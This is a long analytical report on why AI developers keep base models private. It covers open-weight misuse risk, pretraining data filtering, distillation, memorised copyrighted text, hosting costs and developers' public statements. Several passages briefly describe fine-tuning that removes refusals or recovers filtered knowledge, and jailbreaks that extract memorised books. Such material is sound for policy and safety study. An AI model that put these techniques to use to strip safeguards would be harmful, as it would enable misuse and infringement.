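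The study probably overstates the marginal risk in one respect. OpenAI adversarially trained its own model to make it as dangerous as possible, but tested the rival open models more or less as released. With the same training, the rivals would probably have closed some of the gap.

Other weaknesses could make the study too reassuring. The training sets were fairly small, the software tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. Some scores had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

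Every version in the study started from a nearly finished tuned model, so the results don't directly measure what the gpt-oss base model would add. But the tuned model stayed below High even after OpenAI's researchers used their best methods on it. This suggests that a less skilled attacker is unlikely to do better by starting from the base model, which can't yet hold a conversation.

Further pretraining is the main uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it might have raised the scores more than their method did, and a base model could be a better starting point for it. But they also note that the model's biology scores were already in line with its general ability, so an attacker would have no obvious shortfall to make up and might not find it easy to raise the scores this way.

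### Removing dangerous knowledge from the base model

A developer worried about the knowledge in its base model can also keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Unlike refusals, the resulting gaps in knowledge are present in both the base model and the tuned version.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology. This strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They also tried a milder filter for the final stage, using a small classifier to review the flagged documents and restoring the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computation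 needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons research but not dangerous to publish. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

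The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune these base models, and they published the weights. At least on a small scale, a developer can release a base model that lacks a particular kind of dangerous knowledge and can expect it to still lack that knowledge after a moderate amount of tampering.

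The protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment, though they think good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are harmless substitutes for hazardous material. A filtered model can also use hazardous information that the user supplies, although a user who has already found it may not need much help from the model.

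Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models resist misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent the influence campaign with a hundred invented voices. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

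How a developer filters training data seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way, and found similar biology scores. Half of a large dataset may be enough for a model to learn the subject.

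Two papers from late 2026 support the stricter approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* applies it to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

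In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. They alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression trades off against how well the model predicts the text its developer wants it to learn, but the trade-off became more favourable as the models got larger.

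All of these models are far smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base or Kimi K3. No one yet knows whether strict filtering would work as well on a model with a trillion parameters, or what useful science it would remove. A developer would also have to choose filtering before pretraining, so it can't help with a base model that already exists.

### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA's July 2024 report advised the US government to monitor open models without restricting the ones then available. It also recommended collecting and evaluating evidence, and keeping the option of restricting some weights later. The Benton Institute's summary of the recommendations, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists things to assess, including the delay between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one.

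This delay is useful to defenders. If open models trail by a year, governments and companies have a year to see what a new ability can do and prepare for it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the delay is short, but its exact length is uncertain. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months in a journal review published in March, but their figure comes from work published in 2024 and 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), from August, describes the gap as considerably narrower than before. Its example is a biology test on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of one of OpenAI's best closed models, but that result was already a year old, and one test doesn't measure all of a model's abilities. The October study of protein models describes open models spreading the dangerous abilities of leading models "a few months after their release".

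If downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months, a closed developer that withholds its base model delays misuse by a few months at most. After that, a misuser can probably download a comparable model. It needn't be a base model, since a tuned model with its refusals removed would serve most purposes better.

Open releases become riskier as the lag between closed models and equally capable open ones shrinks. NTIA could recommend monitoring in 2024 partly because that lag left time to react. If an open model matches the best closed systems at release, there is no equally capable open model to compare it with, and its marginal risk could be substantial. This risk applies to the tuned version at least as much as to the base model.

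Tse and colleagues accordingly recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well behind. They also recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through further training, instead of by how it behaves when released. By that standard, a tuned model and its base should receive similar ratings. Their example of good practice is GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the tuned model's weights because of concerns about misuse while vetted security partners tested it, then offered hosted access, and published the weights last.

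## What competitive, legal and product reasons are there to keep a base model private?

Releasing a base model may hurt its developer's business even if the developer considers the model safe to release. Rivals could build on it, authors could use its output as evidence in court, and hosting it could cost more than it earns. Some of these reasons apply equally to a tuned model, so they can't explain why a developer would withhold only the base model.

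### What a rival gains from published weights

Goedecke (2025), in *Why AI labs offer so many different models*, calls pretraining "by far the most expensive, time-consuming and important operation" an AI company performs. Goedecke builds AI products at GitHub and claims no inside knowledge, but the Allen Institute's figures for Olmo 3 are consistent with this. A company that started from the published 32-billion-parameter base would skip 47 of the 56 days of training, or 84%.

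Anyone who downloads a base model's finished weights avoids paying for both the final training run and the failed attempts that came before it. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in computing, and that the whole project, including preliminary experiments and mistakes, cost about $49 million. Both figures are rough, and he thought the second could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

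This is a reason to withhold the weights but not hosted access, because a rival that can only query a base model still has to pretrain its own.

The competitive reason for withholding a base model is also weaker once the tuned weights are public, because a rival can skip pretraining by fine-tuning those instead. The rival would still have to train over the developer's choices about style, refusals and reasoning, and it couldn't run an experiment like R1-Zero, which started from a base model. For a company that wants to sell its own assistant, these limits are more an inconvenience than a barrier.

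Publishing the base model alongside the tuned one might also help rivals, who could compare the two to see what post-training changed and narrow down how the developer did it. This is a plausible worry for a developer whose advantage lies in post-training, though nobody seems to have shown that a rival learned a developer's methods this way.

### What open weights did and didn't speed up

Cottier studied how the ability to build models like GPT-3 spread from OpenAI to others, and what helped or slowed that spread. His case studies are useful here because the models were trained to predict text, as base models are.

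The leading companies didn't need anyone else's weights. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and by December DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. In Cottier's view, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but didn't know how useful such a model would be until they read OpenAI's paper.

Outsiders waited about two years for weights comparable to GPT-3's. Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022, and researchers had to apply for access. Google and DeepMind already had better models by then, so Cottier doubted that the release did much to help develop more advanced ones. It mainly let more people experiment with prompts and fine-tuning, which improved results on particular tasks. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run such a model themselves.

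Other kinds of openness also helped the followers more than the leaders. Cottier guessed that the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, by two months, but OPT-175B by only two weeks. He says he has low confidence in many of his estimates, and they all come from one short period in one field.

OPT-175B trailed the leading models by two years when it was released, whereas the best open models of 2026 seem to trail by months. A base model published today therefore saves a follower more than OPT-175B did. The leaders still have little to gain, since they have their own base models. The most likely beneficiary is a company that can afford good post-training but not the largest pretraining runs.

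The advantage of keeping a base model private also shrinks with time. Meta spent about $6 million on computing for the whole OPT-175B project, roughly an eighth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 two years earlier, partly because it had better hardware. Competition can explain why a developer withholds a new base model, but it poorly explains why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private long after rivals had overtaken it.

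### Distillation works on tuned models

Companies also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. The rival only needs to ask the developer's model questions and save the answers, so this can happen even if the developer never publishes any weights.

The best-documented complaint is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

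| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

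These are allegations, and Anthropic hasn't published the records behind them, though it describes evidence such as matching internet addresses and payment methods. It uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. It concedes that distillation is legitimate and common when companies apply it to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the complaint for Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

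Even if every allegation is true, keeping Claude's base model private did nothing to prevent the alleged conduct. The skills in the table come largely from post-training. A base model would make a poor grader, because it may continue the list of criteria instead of applying it. A rival could sample ordinary text from a hosted base model and pretrain on that, but it would mostly get imitations of web pages, and it could collect real ones itself. It would learn more if it also had the probability of each token, but the developer can choose not to disclose those probabilities.

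Publishing a base model can make distillation easier, because a distiller needs a model to train, as the Alpaca team needed LLaMA. A company without its own base model can download one and pay for another model's answers to train it on. But any strong base model will do, so a developer that withholds its own removes only one of several options. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't need a published base model because they had their own.

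A developer that fears distillation has more reason to restrict its tuned model than its base model. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), a press article from April, argues that protection against distillation was one commercial benefit of giving only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Another was leverage over companies such as Cursor, whose coding tool lets customers switch between different developers' models. Cursor can't offer a model it has no access to, so some customers may choose the developer's own tool. Mythos is a tuned model, and both benefits come from restricting a product that people want to buy, so they apply less to its base model, which few people want to buy.

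### Copyright and memorised text

Copyright is a reason for keeping a model private that applies more specifically to base models. Language models memorise some of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Post-training usually makes this text harder to extract than it is from the base model.

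In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two ideas that people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights hold the text in some form, and the text is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. A model can therefore have memorised a passage that nobody has managed to extract. Researchers usually want a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they count it as extraction, because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

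Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, gave base models the first 200 words of passages from 16 copyrighted novels and checked whether they continued with something close to the real next 50 words. Llama 3 8B did so 0.2% of the time and Llama 3 70B 10.5%. Meta's tuned versions copied significantly less, but a version of Llama 2 that other researchers tuned on public data showed a weaker reduction. The effect therefore depends on how a developer does its post-training, and Meta hasn't published the data that would explain its success. Chen and colleagues also found that post-training may increase looser kinds of copying, such as reusing a novel's plot or characters, which can infringe copyright too.

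A larger and more recent comparison has disputed numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. It measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of five or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The base model scored as high as 92.0%, while the tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami raised its scores on the tested books to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

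Cooper argues that this measure is invalid. Five words is far below the usual standard, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of each excerpt, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from words it had just read. In 24 of the study's 243 main results, the measure counts 20% to 51% of a book as memorized, although the model never produced a matching passage longer than 20 words. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high a model can score without having memorized any of the book.

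These objections apply more to the individual scores than to the difference between them. The tuned model's scores may be mostly noise, but the researchers used the same measure on both versions, and noise alone is unlikely to account for a difference of nearly 70 points. The base model almost certainly reproduces more text than the tuned model, though how much more is unknown. Evidence that meets the stricter standard also suggests that Llama's weights contain memorized text. Cooper and co-authors had earlier extracted almost the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, in order, from Llama 3.1 70B.

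All of these tests tried to make the model reproduce books. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured how often base models copy training data when nobody is trying to make them. They used three models whose training data is public, including Olmo 3 32B, and searched that data for each output. Between 14 and 52 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of at least 50 tokens when the prompt was the opening of a training document, compared with at most 3 in 10,000 when it was an ordinary sentence that wasn't in the data.

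The models often reproduced as much training text from an empty prompt or a single common word as from the opening of a document. Most of it was boilerplate that appears many times in the training data, such as software licences, code and templates, and few rights-holders would sue over that. Barmina and colleagues didn't test tuned models, so their study can't show how much post-training would have reduced the copying.

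### Is the copy in the weights or in the output?

How much a developer gains in law from withholding a base model depends on what a court treats as the infringing copy.

If the weights count as a copy, a developer gains very little by withholding only the base model, because the tuned weights probably contain most of the same text. Cooper notes that chat models tend not to reproduce training data under standard tests, but that jailbreaks and fine-tuning can bring it out. Morris's experiment with gpt-oss-20b suggests the same is true when a developer releases only the tuned model. To avoid this kind of claim, a developer would have to withhold the tuned weights as well.

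In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found no infringement on this point because the image model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. They add that a developer could then be liable in every country where it distributes the model, even if it trained the model in a country with more permissive law.

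If copyright liability depends on what a model outputs, a base model is riskier. In the United States, much depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) is the most relevant case, because it concerned books that Meta had used to train Llama, and Meta publishes Llama's base weights. The court ruled for Meta. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor in this case and in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Cooper notes that the judge in *Kadrey* thought harm to the market for books could count against fair use, but found that the plaintiffs hadn't demonstrated it.

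Releasing a base model for download may also weaken a developer's copyright defence. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office suggested that copying whole works for training may weigh less heavily against a developer that effectively limits what its model can output. A downloadable base model lacks the limits that tuning and a filter provide. A developer that hosts its base model can still filter the output for copied text, as Google does with Gemini, which sometimes returns an empty answer and names the book that the blocked text came from.

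The legal reason is therefore strongest for a developer that publishes tuned weights and wants to be able to tell a court that it tried to prevent copying. Even then, withholding the base model is only a partial defence, because anyone can fine-tune the published model. In 2026, would-be plaintiffs were contacting Cooper to ask whether they could rely on evidence from such fine-tuning.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

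The AI Act also affects developers that publish models in Europe. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The Act exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. A model whose licence has commercial restrictions, like Kimi K3's, may not qualify either.

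These duties don't depend on whether a model has been post-trained. A developer that already offers the tuned version in Europe has to meet them anyway, and its summary of the pretraining data would cover both versions, so publishing the base model as well probably adds little work. The duties are a greater deterrent to a small team that has nothing else on the European market and wants to release only a base model.

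### The cost of a model that few people use

A developer may also keep a base model offline because offering it would lose money. Ordinary customers want an assistant, and OpenAI's usage figures and Hugging Face's download counts suggest low demand for base models.

A hosted model has to stay loaded on its own processors whether or not anyone is using it. In 2022, Cottier of Rethink Priorities estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3, cost $240 for 24 hours and could produce 150 million English words in that time. He estimated that the same number of words from GPT-3 would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API, or about $27 per million.

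Suppose a developer keeps one copy of such a model running all the time, charges the old GPT-3 price, and has no other expenses. If customers use a fraction u of its capacity, then:

cost per million words = $240 / (150 × u)

| Share of capacity used | Words per day | Cost per million words |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 million | $1.60 |
| 10% | 15 million | $16 |
| 6% | 9 million | $27 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | $160 |

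The developer breaks even at about 6% of capacity. At 1%, it spends six times what it earns. The hardware costs $87,600 for the year, and a model that needed ten times as much would cost $876,000. These figures are only a rough estimate because they leave out staff, spare machines and safety filters, and use 2022 prices.

On these assumptions, a base model with few users loses a little money. Even the larger figure is under 2% of Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's development cost. A developer could spend less by running the model only part of the time. Running the smaller model one day a week would cost about $12,500 a year, and researchers could schedule their experiments for that day.

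The rent understates the cost when processors are scarce. If paying customers would otherwise have used the same machine at full capacity at the GPT-3 price, the developer loses $4,000 a day in sales, about 17 times the rent. Processors were scarce in 2026. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that Anthropic had limited how much customers could use Claude, and describes the shortage as another reason to restrict Mythos, which cost five times as much to use as Opus 4.6.

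Goedecke thinks closed developers don't sell their base models partly because the models are too big. In this account, a company trains the largest base model it can and then distils it into smaller models that are cheaper to serve, so the base model would cost more to run than anything the company sells. This may be true of some closed developers, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose V4 base and tuned models are the same size.

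The cost of running a model is a reason not to host any unpopular model, tuned or not. A developer avoids that cost by publishing the weights, because whoever uses the model then pays for the processors.

Demand might also be higher if customers knew what a base model was good for. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares base and tuned models on a test of recalling exact facts. In one model family, the base version completing text scored 0.116 higher overall than the tuned version in a chat format, and it did better on every type of fact. A company that needed to fill in a large database might prefer the base model. But the company would have to know how to prompt it, and could download a base model that was good enough.

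### Embarrassing output

Goedecke's other reason is the risk of bad publicity. He expects that a base model would readily explain how to make methamphetamine or encourage a user to commit suicide, and that screenshots would then circulate with the company's name on them.

Reputational risk applies more specifically to base models than most of the other reasons do. A tuned model with its refusals removed can write the same embarrassing text, but its developer can blame whoever removed them, while the developer of a base model has nobody else to blame. The risk is also greater for a company that the public associates with a polite assistant, since many people who see a screenshot wouldn't know that a base model is different from the assistant.

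There is little evidence for this motive, however. OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek have all released base models under their own names, so evidently none of them thought the risk of embarrassment was too great. A developer can also reduce the risk without withholding the model from everyone, by requiring users to get permission before they publish outputs, as OpenAI did with janus.

### Why a company might publish one anyway

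Open weights cost a developer potential sales but can bring in money indirectly. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, describes several ways. Outside developers build products on the model and make it more efficient to run, and the original developer can use their improvements. Early adoption can make a model a standard that competitors find hard to displace, and can lead to licensing income later. NTIA cites a 2023 report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2.

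A company may also earn money from something people need to run the model, such as computing. In 2023 Microsoft supported Llama 2, even though this might reduce the value of its partner OpenAI. It told a reporter that giving developers a choice of models would help make its cloud the usual place for AI work. Alibaba also rents out computing, so it has a similar incentive to publish Qwen models.

Free weights can push down rivals' prices. If many companies can host the same model, they compete until the price is close to the cost of running it. The drop could be large, since by Cottier's figures a fully used copy of BLOOM produced a million words for $1.60, while OpenAI was charging about $27 for the same amount from GPT-3. A company that makes little money selling access to its own models has less to lose from such a drop than OpenAI does.

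NTIA also describes the drawbacks of releasing weights. When people run a model themselves, its developer usually can't see how they use it, so it misses feedback that a closed developer can learn from. Users also modify open models in many different ways, which makes it harder to serve all the versions cheaply. NTIA doubts that open weights would do much to change competition among the most advanced models, because so few companies can afford to train them.

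Most of these benefits come from publishing the tuned model, which is what most companies want to build on. Releasing the base model also attracts a smaller group of users who do their own post-training, and they can be disproportionately important. For example, so many teams tried to reproduce R1-Zero on Qwen2.5 base models that much of that research produced methods Alibaba could be confident would work on its own models.

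## Do developers' stated reasons fit what they did?

Developers could keep a base model private for any of these reasons, but they have rarely said publicly which ones mattered. Their explanations are usually about weights or technical details in general, rather than base models specifically. The clearest exception is OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. It also withheld the training data and training code.

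GPT-2 was a base model, but OpenAI didn't withhold it for that reason. OpenAI had no assistant version to release instead, so it chose between releasing a large base model and a small one. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement is good evidence that the company once worried about people misusing a base model, but it gives no evidence on whether a base model is more dangerous than a tuned one.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with versions of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the gaps between stages gave the company time to study each model's risks and benefits. At each stage, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, whether anyone was misusing the earlier versions, and how soon others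 would build their own. It released the May version partly because it thought many other groups could already train something similar.

Selected outsiders got the full model months before the public did. In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, and by August OpenAI was working with four institutions:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe false text written by a model.
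- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists.
- The University of Oregon studied bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can detect the model's writing after fine-tuning.

Some of the findings supported caution. The Middlebury researchers showed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

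OpenAI published the full model anyway, and its explanation resembles the later idea of marginal risk. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase of 0.19 points made it more inclined to release the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had released larger models since August. But comparing each version only with the one before it makes every step look small, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May.

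According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's report concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. OpenAI didn't use staged release for GPT-3, whose weights it never published at any size. It did something like a research partnership when it gave a few researchers access to GPT-4-base.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computation used, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI gave these reasons for withholding information, not for withholding access to the model. It published GPT-4-base's exam scores in the same report and offered researchers access to the base model that month. It also planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could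 advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, weighed the company's two reasons in an interview the day after GPT-4 launched, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models improved, and said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour open-sourcing in its early years. In a talk dated April 2023, he said that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to drive the decision (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

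This fits poorly with OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which Sutskever co-wrote and which cited misuse as the reason for withholding a far weaker model. OpenAI may have become less worried about text generators after nine months with no strong evidence of misuse. Its business may also have played a part, since it had no commercial product in 2019 but was selling access to its models by 2023.

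Vincent asked Sutskever about technical details and open-sourcing, not about hosting a base model. Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

A private email shows that competition can also be a reason to publish. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman wasn't writing for the public, so it is better evidence of motive than a press statement.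 But it doesn't specify whether the model would be base or tuned, and OpenAI published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost three years later.

Competition seems to have shaped gpt-oss too. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman had earlier admitted, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that the release wouldn't reveal the techniques behind its best products. If Patel is right, OpenAI considered its rivals when deciding what to publish. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI withheld the base models for competitive reasons, but it isn't direct evidence that it did.

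### Meta from 2024 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an open letter in 2024 that called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as arguing that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models. Meta released the Llama 3.1 base models that year, but he was arguing for open models in general. Even then he acknowledged that a large enough jump in capability might make release unsafe.

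Zuckerberg took a narrower position on 30 July 2025. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* warns that AI more capable than humans will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be careful about what it open-sources. He did not name a model or a level of capability at which Meta would stop publishing, and he did not distinguish between base and tuned models.

A year later Meta moved back towards openness. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a set of small models, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that American open models should be the best in the world, ahead of Chinese ones. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

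Meta's return to open weights fits either concern about misuse or a desire to compete, although Zuckerberg mostly argued from competition. Meta's models had presumably become more capable since 2025, which might have led a company worried only about misuse to publish less. But Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in July, which lowered the additional risk from releasing another strong open model.

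### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Kimi K3 also set off a dispute over whether the US government should restrict Chinese open-weight models. In a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft (2026) and other companies defended open weights as a way to make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories. OpenAI was among the later ones, and Anthropic didn't sign.

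In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought open weights could carry more risk than closed models, because developers can't easily add safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said tests should determine how much extra risk open weights pose.

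Amodei also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so he has publicly connected open weights with misuse for more than seven years. His main examples have changed from fake text to cyberattacks and biological weapons. His three objections apply to any downloadable model, base or tuned, but not to a base model that Anthropic hosts itself.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

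OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days after Amodei's statement, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both say restricting weights helps prevent misuse, but it quoted neither company. OpenAI had just signed a letter in favour of open weights. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI wants open models to stay legal but prefers to keep its own best models closed. However, it isn't clear from Axios' single sentence which models OpenAI meant.

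The table sets out what each statement covers.

| Date | Speaker | Main reason given | Subject | About a base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Misuse | Withholding GPT-2's weights | Yes |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Competition and safety | Withholding GPT-4's technical details | No |
| March 2023 | Sutskever | Competition first, safety later | Technical details and open-sourcing | No |
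| 2024 | Zuckerberg | Wider access, no loss of revenue | Publishing open models | Not specifically |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | New safety concerns | Limits on open-sourcing | No |
| July 2026 | Amodei | Misuse, loss of control | Risks of open weights | No |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, as paraphrased by Axios | Misuse | Restricting weights | No |

OpenAI's reasons for hosting GPT-3 in 2020 also concerned base models, as did its later retirement notices. But no statement here explains why a developer would publish a tuned model and withhold its base, or host one and not the other.

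### What each motive predicts

Since the statements leave so much out, the developers' conduct is worth checking as well. Each motive should lead to somewhat different behaviour:

- A developer worried about misuse should restrict its more capable models more tightly, relax once equally capable models are public, and let in researchers it has vetted.
- A developer worried about competitors should keep secrets even from vetted outsiders, but should be willing to publish a model that no longer leads.
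- A developer managing a product line should retire weak models that few people use, and give customers a normal commercial notice period.

A developer might relax its limits over time under either of the first two motives, but for different reasons. A developer protecting its lead would have less reason to withhold a model once a rival built a better one, even if the rival's model was closed. A developer trying to prevent misuse would have less reason only once outsiders could download a comparable model. DeepMind announced a better closed model than GPT-3, Gopher, in December 2021, and outsiders got access to comparable weights in May 2022. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so its behavior fits neither prediction.

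The next table compares five decisions with the predictions. "Good" means the decision matches nearly all the predictions that apply to it, "partial" means it matches some, and "poor" means it matches few or none.

| Decision | Misuse | Competition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | Good: the largest version came last, after partners had studied it | Partial: OpenAI published after larger models appeared, but had already shared it with outsiders | Poor: OpenAI had no product line to manage |
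| code-davinci-002, retirement (2023–24) | Partial: researchers kept access, but the public had used it freely | Poor: OpenAI let researchers in and never published the outdated weights | Partial: newer models replaced it, but it was popular and the first notice was three days |
| davinci-002, retirement (2026) | Poor: OpenAI withdrew a weak model when stronger ones were public | Poor: OpenAI didn't publish it after it stopped leading | Good: it was weak, usage was declining, and customers had a year's notice |
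| GPT-4-base, gated access (from 2023) | Partial: vetted researchers got in, but OpenAI didn't relax later | Partial: OpenAI kept it from the public, but not from every outsider | Poor: it was OpenAI's newest and strongest base model |
| Two Qwen3 base models, never published (2025) | Poor: larger base models were already public | Partial: they were the bases of Qwen's best models, but stayed private as rivals advanced | Poor: users kept asking for them |

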